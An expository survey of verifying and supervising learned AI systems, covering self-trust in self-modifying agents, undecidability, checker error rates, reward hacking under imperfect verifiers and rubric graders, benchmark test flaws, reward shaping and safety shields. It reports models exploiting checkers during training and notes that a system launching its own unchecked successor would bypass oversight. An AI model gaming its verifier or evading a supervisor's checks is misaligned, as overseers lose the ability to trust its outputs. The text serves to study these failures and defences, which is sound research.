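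Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave the problem its standard form in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent takes an action only after proving, in a theory *T*, that the action achieves its goal. Suppose it considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. The agent can't predict each of the successor's actions, because the successor may learn things the agent doesn't know. It knows only that the successor will have proved in *T* that each action achieves the goal. To approve the successor, the agent has to infer that an action achieves the goal from the fact that *T* proves it does. By Löb's theorem, *T* can't justify that inference in general. The agent could approve a successor with a weaker theory, but that successor could approve only one with a still weaker theory, and after enough generations the theory would have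 no strength left.

One of the paper's technical ways round the obstacle uses a whole number κ whose value the theory leaves open. An axiom scheme states that if κ is greater than zero, anything the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. This is slightly less than full self-trust, so Löb's theorem doesn't make the theory inconsistent. If a successor proves that its plan is safe for κ steps, its parent can conclude that the plan is safe for κ − 1 steps, and the parent's own step brings the total back to κ. Because κ has no fixed value, the parent and every later successor can use the same theory.

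An agent can thus approve an equal, but the guarantee covers only an unspecified finite number of steps. The work also concerns agents that act on proofs in largely deterministic worlds. Its extension to uncertain worlds is crude, and the work leaves open what rule a self-modifying agent should follow when it has only probabilities.

### A probabilistic truth predicate

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász worked on the probabilistic side of the problem in the same year. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. A language can't contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a function P that gives the probability its reasoner assigns to each of its own sentences. The assignment has to be coherent, so a provable sentence gets probability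 1, and it has to satisfy a reflection condition. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers *a* and *b*:

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1

The reasoner is certain of its own probabilities to any desired precision. To see how this avoids the liar paradox, let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1/2".

- If P(G) were below 1/2, the reasoner would be certain that it was below 1/2. It would then be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1.
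- If P(G) were above 1/2, the reasoner would be certain of that too. It would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.
- P(G) is therefore exactly 1/2. The condition makes the reasoner certain that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower range around 1/2, but never that it is exactly 1/2.

The small remaining doubt about the exact value prevents the contradiction. The authors proved that such a coherent assignment exists. Kripke's approach leaves some sentences without a truth value, whereas theirs gives every sentence a probability, and MIRI's announcement quotes their view that "very little is lost" by this.

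A supervisor could not use the result directly, because the proof shows that P exists but doesn't give a way to compute it. P also can't assign probability 1 to both its own coherence and the reflection condition. If it did, then by the three cases above it would assign probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is exactly 1/2. It would then assign probability 1 to G being false, so P(G) would be 0 rather than 1/2. Self-trust is therefore again incomplete, although the gap is much smaller than it is for proof.

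Logical induction, published in 2016, added a computable method that treats probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs bet on mathematical sentences. Prices must be set so that, roughly, no trading program that runs in polynomial time and risks only a finite amount can make unlimited profits. The prices of provable sentences then approach 1. If the prices concern a consistent theory such as Peano arithmetic, the price of the claim that the theory has no short proof of a contradiction also approaches 1, even if the length that counts as short grows as fast as any computable function. The price of the full consistency statement never reaches 1 even in the limit, as one would expect from Gödel's theorem. These guarantees hold only in the long run, so a supervisor can't use them to judge how far to trust today's price, and the known algorithm is far too slow to run on anything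 substantial.

A contributor to the forum thread *seeking collaborators* reports losing interest in the Löbian approach to tiling because probabilistic results seem strong enough and rely on solutions that look less suspicious. That seems reasonable for agents that must trust their equals, but for a supervisor that issues verdicts on proofs, ordinary downward trust is simpler and gives certainty relative to the supervisor's axioms.

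### Rice's theorem

Most learners aren't formal theories, so one would like to prove things about them as programs. Henry Rice showed in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioral property. This holds for any property that depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack.

The proof uses Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a verifier could always tell whether a program ever issues a forbidden command. For any harmless program *M* and input *w*, we can write a new program that runs *M* on *w* and then issues the command. The new program is unsafe exactly if *M* stops on *w*, so the verifier could decide whether *M* stops, which contradicts Turing's result.

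The theorem rules out a verifier that handles every program, always answers, never accepts an unsafe program, and never rejects a safe one. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe, and it doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length.

### Restricting the learner to programs that halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept Rice's theorem and conclude that designers should stop trying to verify arbitrary systems. They propose building AI systems from components and operations that provably have the desired property, and requiring every system to halt within a fixed number of steps.

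A standard neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of operations for each input. If the input has *L* bits, one could in principle verify the network by running it on all 2^*L* inputs and checking each output. Verification is therefore decidable, but it is infeasible in practice, since 300 bits would require about 2 × 10⁹⁰ runs. The paper instead suggests a method that needs less computation and doesn't verify the network. A judge function checks each output, and if the output fails, the system returns a substitute known to pass. Every output the system returns therefore passes the check, however the network behaves. The method adds running time and loses some accuracy when the substitute replaces a useful answer.

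The guarantee is weaker for agents that call a language model in a loop. A single call halts because the model's operators cap the number of tokens, but the loop may run forever, and a judge that approves individual outputs has not approved the whole course of action. Melo and colleagues recommend a counter, or a similar device inside the model, that forces the agent into a final state. They want few enough final states, perhaps 32, that human specialists can study each one. They concede that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned, and they assume that someone has already written a correct judge function.

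Gumbau Mezquita objects in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (June 2026), an unreviewed preprint, that halting only moves the difficulty. Exhaustive search can check a single finite system. But a self-modifying system may turn into any of infinitely many finite systems, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can even list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. Checking a single finite system can also take impossibly long. Exhaustive search could in principle find the best move in chess, but the game has about 10⁴⁴ positions, too many to search in practice.

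The point about computing time is good, and Melo and colleagues had largely granted it. The point about self-modification applies only if the supervisor has to issue one certificate in advance for everything the system may become. If each new version instead stays switched off until a sound checker has accepted it, every version that runs is safe, even though nobody could have predicted which versions the system would propose or whether the checker would accept another. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option and counts the waiting time as its drawback. He also argues that a chain of separate certificates never adds up to a certificate of lasting safety. But if no version can run without a certificate, safety requires only the separate certificates. The arrangement depends on the supervisor's authority over which versions run, since a system that could start its own successor would bypass the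 checker.

### The regress of supervisors

The same preprint argues that adding supervisors above supervisors can't help. The question of who verifies the verifier is old, and Gumbau Mezquita credits Roman Yampolskiy with an informal version from 2017. His own version has four steps:

1. A supervisor weaker than the system it audits sees only part of the system's behaviour. The system can change its behaviour on some input outside that part, and the supervisor's verdict will stay the same.
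2. To avoid such blind spots, a supervisor must be able to represent everything a general system can compute, so it must be a general system itself.
3. A general supervisor modifies itself. By Rice's theorem, applied to the property of staying correct after a modification, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it will remain a correct supervisor.
4. A further supervisor placed above it has the same problem. Any finite tower therefore has an uncertified top, and an infinite tower has no certified level at all.

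The first step assumes that the supervisor judges by samples of behaviour and accepts whenever the samples look right, and it is clearly correct under that assumption. But a supervisor can also read the program or demand a proof about it. A three-line proof shows that a program that doubles its input gives an even result for every whole number, which no finite set of tests could show. The supervisor can also reject whatever it can't verify. The preprint dismisses supervisors that reject systems whose observed behaviour is correct, because some of those systems will be safe. This is a real drawback, since it makes the checker incomplete, but an incomplete checker can still be sound. Lean's kernel rejects a true theorem that comes without a valid proof, and mathematicians don't consider this a failure of the kernel.

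The argument's second step overstates a modest ability. Representing any computation requires only a general programming language, which a very small program can interpret, so this ability doesn't make a supervisor generally intelligent. A supervisor also needs less insight if the learner has to supply the evidence, as provers supply proofs to Lean's kernel. Similarly, a vehicle's safety monitor can hand control to a simple backup controller without understanding the learned one. In both cases the supervisor is simpler than the learner but can overrule it because it has authority.

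Designers can also help by building learners that are easy to check, as Melo and colleagues recommend. The preprint acknowledges that this works and describes two methods. In "shielding", a monitor written in a simple, decidable language surrounds the learner. In "proof-carrying code", the learner attaches a proof of safety to any action it proposes. If a shield limits a system to a small set of permitted modifications, the theorem on self-modification may not apply. However, a shielded system can't do anything that the monitor's language can't express, and a system using proof-carrying code can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long. How much this matters depends on the task, since a conversational assistant could hardly attach a proof to each remark, while a prover loses nothing by having to submit proofs.

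Many supervisors also don't need to judge whole programs. Rice's theorem is about what a program will do on every input, while checking one result requires only that the checker halts on that result. The regress argument doesn't address a supervisor that checks each output before anyone uses it, however opaque the learner is. The weakness of this approach, which Melo and colleagues found in loops, is that a series of acceptable outputs may add up to an unacceptable outcome.

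The third step is the least well supported. The theorem behind the regress assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, on the grounds that a supervisor must be able to represent general computation. But a program can do that without changing, and Gumbau Mezquita's own results allow lasting certification for a system that has stopped changing, such as a fixed checker. The theorem also assumes that a system's next version depends only on its current input-output behaviour and not on its code or internal parameters, which is untrue of most systems that people train or edit.

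A tower can therefore end in a small supervisor that doesn't change. Gödel's theorem still prevents that supervisor from proving its own logic consistent. People have to trust it on other grounds, such as having read all its code, compared it with independently written checkers, and used its axioms for decades without finding a contradiction.

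## Correctness conditions for learned components

People usually set the correctness condition for a learned component by labelling examples, writing tests, stating a formal specification, or writing criteria for another model to apply. The choice affects who decides what "correct" means, what happens when the learner produces an unforeseen output, and what resources each verdict requires.

### Four ways to say what is correct

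With labelled examples, the correctness condition is just a list of inputs and the outputs that annotators judged right for them. A label on one photograph of a stop sign doesn't determine the right output for the next photograph, so the supervisor can't judge outputs on unlabelled inputs. Labelling takes a lot of work because a person usually has to supply each label, but comparing an output with a label takes almost no effort.

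Even this comparison can go wrong when a correct answer comes in an unexpected form. "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number but different strings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic verdicts on language models. It reports that four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all of which were mathematically identical to the answer key. The labels may also be wrong, as are about 20% of those in PRM800K, a collection of verdicts on individual steps of mathematical solutions.

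An executable checker runs the learner's output. For a sorting function, a programmer lists some inputs with the right results, and the checker accepts any program that reproduces them. This defines correctness only for the listed inputs, so a passing program can do anything on the others. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, 80-fold, pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. Tests can usually be run on every training attempt, but good ones are hard to write. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the known correct fix.

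A formal specification is a statement in a logical language. For behaviour over time, engineers often use temporal logic, which adds operators such as G, "at every moment", and F≤3, "at some moment within the next three seconds". Let *p* mean that a pedestrian is less than 10 metres ahead of a car and *s* that the car is standing still. The formula

G(*p* → F≤3 *s*)

then means that whenever a pedestrian is less than 10 metres ahead, the car comes to a standstill within three seconds. If a pedestrian appears at second 4 and is gone a moment later, a car that stops at second 6 satisfies the formula. A car still rolling at second 7, without having stopped, violates it. If the recording ends at second 5 with the car still moving, it doesn't settle the matter.

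The formula applies to situations its author never considered, sometimes with results the author would not have wanted. A car that hits the pedestrian at second 5 and stops at second 6 satisfies it, and so does a car that never leaves the garage. An engineer also has to connect *p* to a sensor. If the sensor misses a child in a costume, *p* is false and the formula requires nothing. Checking one recorded drive takes a single pass through the data, but proving that every possible drive satisfies the formula may be infeasible. Even without a proof, a monitor can sometimes enforce the formula while the car is moving.

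Written criteria are useful when nobody can write a test. For a medical question, for example, an expert lists what a good answer should contain, and a grader model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each criterion a weight. With positive weights, the score is the weight of the credited criteria divided by the total weight, so a response that earns criteria worth 5 and 2 out of 10 scores 0.7. The score's meaning depends on both the expert's criteria and how the grader reads them. A grader will return a verdict on almost anything, and some have approved a response consisting only of a colon. Each verdict requires running a language model, and Mahmoud and colleagues say that developers often use weak graders partly because strong ones are expensive.

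### Soundness, completeness and accepted errors

A sound checker never accepts an incorrect result, and a complete checker accepts every correct one. A checker's false-positive rate is the share of incorrect results it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct results it rejects. A sound checker has a false-positive rate of zero, but measuring zero doesn't prove soundness. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) notes that the zero measured in its own evaluation holds only for the cases generated, not for all possible outputs.

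Suppose a learner produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are correct. A complete checker with a false-positive rate of 2% accepts all 100, plus 18 of the 900 wrong ones. Of the 118 accepted outputs, 18 are wrong, or about 15%. In general, if a share *c* of the outputs is correct, the false-positive rate is *a* and the false-negative rate is *b*, then

wrong share of accepted outputs = *a*(1 − *c*) / [*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)*c*]

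The result depends heavily on how often the learner is correct. With the same checker, if only 10 of the 1,000 outputs were correct, about 20 of the 30 accepted outputs would be wrong. If 900 were correct, only 2 of the 902 accepted outputs would be wrong. So even if nearly all the outputs a checker accepts on easy problems are correct, most of those it accepts on hard problems can be wrong, because the learner is correct less often.

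The table applies the formula to measured rates, assuming that one output in ten is correct. Gupta and Joshi report all the rates. The rates for MATH-500, a set of competition problems, come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The rates for the reward model, a network trained to score answers, come from tests with artificially corrupted wrong answers.

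| Checker | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Wrong share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 78% |
| Reward model AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 23% |

Rules that match answers to a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Language models mostly err by accepting wrong ones, but the reward model shows that a learned checker can also be too strict. Rule-based checkers also do worse outside mathematics, accepting 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions.

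Almost all such error rates describe how a checker performs on a fixed set of outputs. One checker that worked without an answer key accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model but 83% of those from a strong one. If a supervisor measures its checker's error rates before training, those rates may therefore be wrong by the end.

### What training does to accepted errors

If training raised the probability of all 118 accepted outputs in the example by the same factor, the learner would eventually produce only accepted outputs, and 15% of them would still be wrong. But training may raise them unequally. The 18 wrong outputs might all use the same trick, so that reinforcing one reinforces the others, while the 100 correct ones each need different reasoning.

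Suppose each round of training multiplies the weight of wrong accepted outputs by 2 and the weight of correct outputs by 1.5, leaves the weight of rejected outputs unchanged, and then rescales all the weights to add up to 100%.

| Rounds | Accepted | Wrong share of accepted outputs | Correct share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 15% | 10% |
| 5 | 60% | 43% | 34% |
| 10 | 96% | 76% | 23% |
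| 20 | over 99.9% | 98% | 2% |

The learner improves at first. An engineer who checked its answers by hand after five rounds would find more than three times as many correct ones as at the start. With more rounds, however, the share of wrong answers approaches 100%. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so it gives no warning of this.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for training on automatic verdicts. They assume a fixed, complete checker and training in infinitely small steps. Let *C*, *W* and *R* be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise the log-probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected outputs fastest, and let *q* be the wrong share of accepted outputs. Then *q* grows exactly when

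(*W* − *C*) · (*C* − *R*) + *q*‖*W* − *C*‖² > 0

The first term is positive if moving the model from rejected towards correct outputs also moves it from correct towards wrongly accepted ones. If this term is negative enough, *q* falls. The second term is never negative, and it grows with *q* if the directions stay the same, so accepted errors can help produce more accepted errors.

Moya and colleagues designed an experiment to make it easy for a model to pass a check with wrong answers. They trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, using a checker that examined only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits and a wrong beginning. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct, 30% wrongly accepted and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted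 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

Nobody could have discovered from the checker's verdicts alone that some accepted answers were wrong. The training record would have been identical if every accepted answer had been correct, because the checker would have returned the same verdicts. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor restricted to this record can distinguish the two cases. Their remedy adds a second source of verdicts. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and used the results to adjust the updates, 95.2% of the final answers were correct.

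Not every false positive has this effect. A learner can't learn to cause errors that occur at random. Gupta and Joshi describe a model whose accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even though the trainers reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions. Without reversals, it reached 75.85%. Another model collapsed when they reversed the verdicts on 30%. Tests that accepted some wrong programs raised one model's training score by 8 points but left its accuracy on other problems unchanged. By contrast, when a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the trigger "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The false-positive rate therefore matters less than whether the learner can find a repeatable way to produce false positives, including by deliberately exploiting the checker.

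### Verdicts on results and verdicts on steps

A supervisor can judge a solution by its final result alone or by each of its steps. These are different correctness conditions, since a solution can reach the right answer through two errors that cancel out. Judging each step also gives the learner more information, because when a 100-step solution fails, the final result doesn't show which step was responsible.

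One can try to work this out from many attempts. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, calculates how many it takes. Suppose we want to know whether a certain step was sound or flawed, and *d* steps follow it. Let Δ² measure how strongly the two possibilities differ in the situation they produce immediately after the step. Each later step blurs the difference, because good and bad situations can lead to the same next situation. If at most a fraction η survives each step, at most η^*d* × Δ² remains at the end. Telling the possibilities apart with a total error probability of at most ε then requires at least

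*n* ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^*d* × Δ²)

final verdicts from independent attempts, when the remaining difference is small.

For example, suppose a partial solution is either on track or off track, and each later step switches it to the other state with probability 5%. Then η = (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81, and after 20 steps only about 1.5% of the original difference remains. Solving the bound for *d* gives the critical horizon, the greatest distance from the end at which a step can still be judged from final verdicts. It is roughly

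ln(*n*Δ²) / ln(1/η)

With a million verdicts, Δ² = 0.1 and η = 0.9, the horizon is about 109 steps. Doubling the number of verdicts adds fewer than seven steps, while lowering η to 0.7 cuts the horizon to 32.

Repeated attempts from the same partial solution help even less, because they tend to share mistakes. If their results have a correlation of 0.2, 500 attempts are worth only five independent ones. Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 for a language model on school mathematics problems. At that level, no number of attempts is worth more than about two independent ones.

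Checkpoints shorten the distance between a step and the result used to judge it. If every step obscures the effects of earlier steps equally, even spacing is best for the step that is hardest to judge, so a 200-step process with a horizon of 109 steps needs one checkpoint, at step 100. But the sum of the step verdicts is the wrong reward if one bad step ruins the whole solution. A learner that gets each of 100 independent steps right with probability 0.99 averages 99 correct steps, but only 37% of its solutions contain no error.

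The bound concerns the attribution of success or failure to steps. A sound and complete checker still judges a final result correctly however many steps led to it. The bound disappears if nothing blurs the difference between good and bad situations (η = 1). Jia and colleagues proved in 2025 that training on final verdicts needs at most polynomially more data than training on step verdicts, if the data adequately cover the situations a learner may reach. Emadi replies that this condition fails for long chains, because the data needed for coverage grow exponentially with length. Whether it fails for a particular task is an empirical question, and his tests used synthetic chains and fairly short language-model solutions.

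Step verdicts also contain errors unless they come from a proof checker like Lean. In one case Gupta and Joshi describe, a model lost 43% of the reward it had gained from a learned step grader when someone rephrased its answers. Kim and Yun gained little even with Lean's reliable step verdicts, so the theoretical advantage may be small for proofs of that length.

### Misapplied conditions and misstated ones

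A verdict can be wrong because the checker misapplies the condition or because the condition misstates what people wanted. A better checker fixes only the first kind of error, so it would still have accepted the disproof of the misformalized Poincaré conjecture.

OpenAI's audits of two programming benchmarks show how common such failures are and how hard it can be to tell which kind has occurred. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix. The model's change counts as correct if the code then passes hidden tests taken from the original developers' fix.

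OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For instance, one suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the description, so a valid repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single fault in a function for modular roots, but its tests came from a change that repaired three.

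OpenAI audited only 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and it chose ones that its model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. Choosing problems this way works well for finding tests that reject correct work, but poorly for finding tests that accept incorrect work, since a model would tend to pass those.

If the description is the correctness condition, the tests for `get_annotation` misapply it. The modular-root case is less clear, because the tests match what the developers wanted and one could equally say that the description misstates the condition. In both cases, a model that knows the hidden requirements has an advantage. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible, and in one case the model's reasoning showed that it remembered an unmentioned parameter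 from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter examined all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers, five to a task, identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The audit also looked for tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers named this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review did so for 4.1%. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, those models passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

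Mahmoud and colleagues separate the two failures more directly, for written criteria. To measure misapplication, they compared graders with a panel of three frontier models that applied the same criteria to the same answers. On medical questions, GPT-5 wrongly gave credit in 4.4% of judgments and wrongly withheld it in 3.0%. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini's figures were 10.3% and 6.8% on medical questions, and 19.8% and 4.4% on science questions. These are shares of all judgments, so they aren't comparable with the false-positive and false-negative rates in the table above.

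A model was then trained on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, and the criteria for which it had newly earned credit were checked at regular intervals. On medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The panel is fallible, and its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

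Using a stronger grader did not fix the criteria. Gupta and Joshi found that judges applying the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without them preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded answers for including some piece of information, so adding claims tended to earn credit, and the criteria did little to penalise false or irrelevant claims. The judges without criteria were also language models, so their preference is evidence, but not proof, that the criteria misstated the correctness condition.

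## Rules and heuristics that a supervisor gives a learner

Besides judging results, a supervisor can guide the learner with heuristics or restrict it with binding rules. A mistaken rule can block a solution that a mistaken heuristic would only delay. Suppose a theorem has a two-line algebraic proof. If a heuristic tells the prover to try induction, the prover loses time but can still find the short proof. If a binding rule forbids algebraic tactics, the prover can't submit that proof.

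A bad heuristic does little harm only if the learner can tell it apart from the supervisor's verdict. In reinforcement learning the learner often can't, because designers who want to encourage progress usually add a bonus to the reward, and the learner maximises the total.

### Bonuses that leave the ranking of policies unchanged

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give two examples of how an added reward can draw a learner away from its goal. In the first, a designer wants a learner to ride a bicycle to a distant goal and adds a reward for balancing. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles, collecting the balancing reward. In the second, a robot footballer gets a bonus for reaching the ball, and may collect more reward by touching it repeatedly than by scoring.

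The same thing happens when a learner in a corridor stands four steps from a goal worth 10 points and has 100 steps to use. The designer adds 1 point for every step towards the goal and nothing for a step away. Walking straight to the goal earns 4 + 10 = 14 points, but alternating steps towards and away from the goal for all 100 steps earns 50.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to bonuses that don't come from a potential. A potential Φ gives each state a number, usually a rough estimate of how promising the state is. When the learner moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives the bonus

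*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives *t* steps later counts only γ^*t* as much. Along a path *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The term γΦ(*s*₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does the term for every other state between the first and the last. After these cancel, the sum is

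γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

If Φ is zero wherever an attempt can end, the first term vanishes. In a task that never ends, it shrinks towards zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. The total bonus is then −Φ(*s*₀), whatever the learner does. Every policy gains or loses the same amount from a given starting state, so the bonus doesn't change which of two policies is better, or by how much.

In the corridor, if Φ is minus the distance to the goal and γ = 1, a step forwards from distance 4 earns −3 − (−4) = 1 point. The step back loses 1 point, so pacing back and forth no longer gains points.

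The bonus can still speed up learning because it arrives earlier than the reward. A learner that starts by moving at random would otherwise get no useful signal until it happened to reach the goal, but the bonus indicates a direction from the first step. Many learners keep a Q-value for each action in each state, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives the potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one that gets no bonus but starts with the potential added to its initial Q-values. The supervisor's hint therefore works as a first guess that experience can correct.

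*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves the converse that, unless one knows more about the task, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplication by a positive constant may make a worse policy look best. The penalty of −1 per tactic that trains AlphaProof to produce short proofs is one such change, because its total depends on the length of the path and not just on where the path starts. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* cite a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that shaping also works with a potential that varies over time, so a supervisor can revise its hints during training.

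The theorem compares policies but doesn't guarantee that a learner will find the best one in the time available. If a wall separates the learner from the goal, a potential based on straight-line distance will keep drawing it into a dead end, and training may stop before it learns the way round. Even a good potential may not help much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based bonuses with ordinary ones on a humanoid robot and found only marginal gains in learning speed. But the potential-based bonuses were much less sensitive to scaling, so they need less tuning.

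### Shields as games against the environment

A useful binding rule has to forbid actions that would make a later failure unavoidable. A car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, so a rule that only forbids driving over the edge applies too late. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute such rules by treating safety as a game. The system chooses actions, and the environment chooses any outcome that a model of the environment allows. The system wins if it never enters a forbidden state. A shield is a program that permits exactly those actions after which the system can still win, whatever the environment does.

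In a simple example, a water tank has levels from 0 to 5, where 0 (dry) and 5 (overflowing) are forbidden. Opening the valve for one step raises the level by 1 or 2, and the environment determines which. Closing it for one step lowers the level by 1.

| Level | After opening | After closing | The shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 | opening |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 1 | both |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | 2 | closing |
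| 4 | 5 or more | 3 | closing |

At level 3, the shield forbids opening the valve because the environment might add 2, even though it might add only 1 and do no harm. At level 2, the shield leaves the choice to the learner, which may have learned how to save heating energy.

To compute a shield, one starts with all the permitted levels and repeatedly removes any level where neither action is certain to lead to a level still in the set, until no more can be removed. In the tank above, all four levels remain. Suppose instead that opening adds 2 or 3 and closing removes 2. Level 2 is removed first, because closing empties the tank and opening may overflow it. Level 4 is removed next because closing leads to level 2, then level 1 because opening may lead to level 4, and then level 3 because closing leads to level 1. No levels remain, so no shield can protect this tank.

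Alshiekh and colleagues used a 100-litre tank whose valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and there may be no outflow. Their shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game used to compute the shield had 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

A shield can act before the learner, by giving it a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, by replacing any unsafe choice. In the second arrangement, the designer can penalise the unsafe choice or give it the reward that the replacement earned. The latter gives the learner no reason to stop making the unsafe choice. The final policy may contain unsafe choices under either option, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

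The original experiments were small. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or, in one of them, a moving opponent. Only the unshielded learners received negative rewards. In a simple driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield made the player's submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the score the learner reached. In the water tank, both shielded and unshielded learners found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. These results show that a binding rule can also act as guidance, because a learner that can't try disastrous actions spends more time trying other ones.

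All the shields depended on a model of the environment. The model can be coarse and leave out probabilities, but it must include everything that could happen. If a faulty valve can add 3 to the small tank and the model omits this, the shield will let the learner open the valve at level 2, and the tank may overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues called the need for a model the main downside of their method. They also argued that any method needs one where the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment, because without a model nobody could know which actions to forbid.

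### Shielding in 2026

The need for a model of the environment is still the main obstacle to using shielding. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, write that researchers have studied shielding extensively but seldom used it. They attribute this to a lack of convenient software and the expertise needed to model an environment. Their software removes much of the first difficulty. A user can, for example, tell it to block actions with more than a 5% risk of leading to an unsafe state within 15 steps. It also generates models for a collection of small grid worlds. For any other environment, somebody still has to write the model and a function that translates the learner's observations into the model's states.

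Another problem with classical shields is that they block any action that could eventually lead to a forbidden state, however unlikely that is, so they may block almost everything in a realistic environment. Tolerating a small risk could reduce this problem, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield that does so can't, in general, both guarantee that the risk stays within a set limit and permit every safe policy. MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are the usual mathematical model of acting under uncertainty.

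In an example like the one in their proof, a coin toss sends an agent into the left room or the right room. Each room offers a safe action and a dangerous one that always ends in disaster, and the specification allows disaster with a probability of at most 50%. A policy that takes the dangerous action only in the left room meets the limit, and so does one that takes it only in the right room. A shield that interferes with neither policy must allow the dangerous action in both rooms, so it also allows a policy that always takes the dangerous action and ends in disaster every time. The shield can't rule out that policy alone because its decisions depend only on the room the agent is in, while meeting the limit depends on what the agent would do in both rooms.

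Heck and colleagues also construct shields that do guarantee the limit and that become more permissive as they process records of past behaviour. These shields may need large records, and their guarantees hold only within the assumed model.

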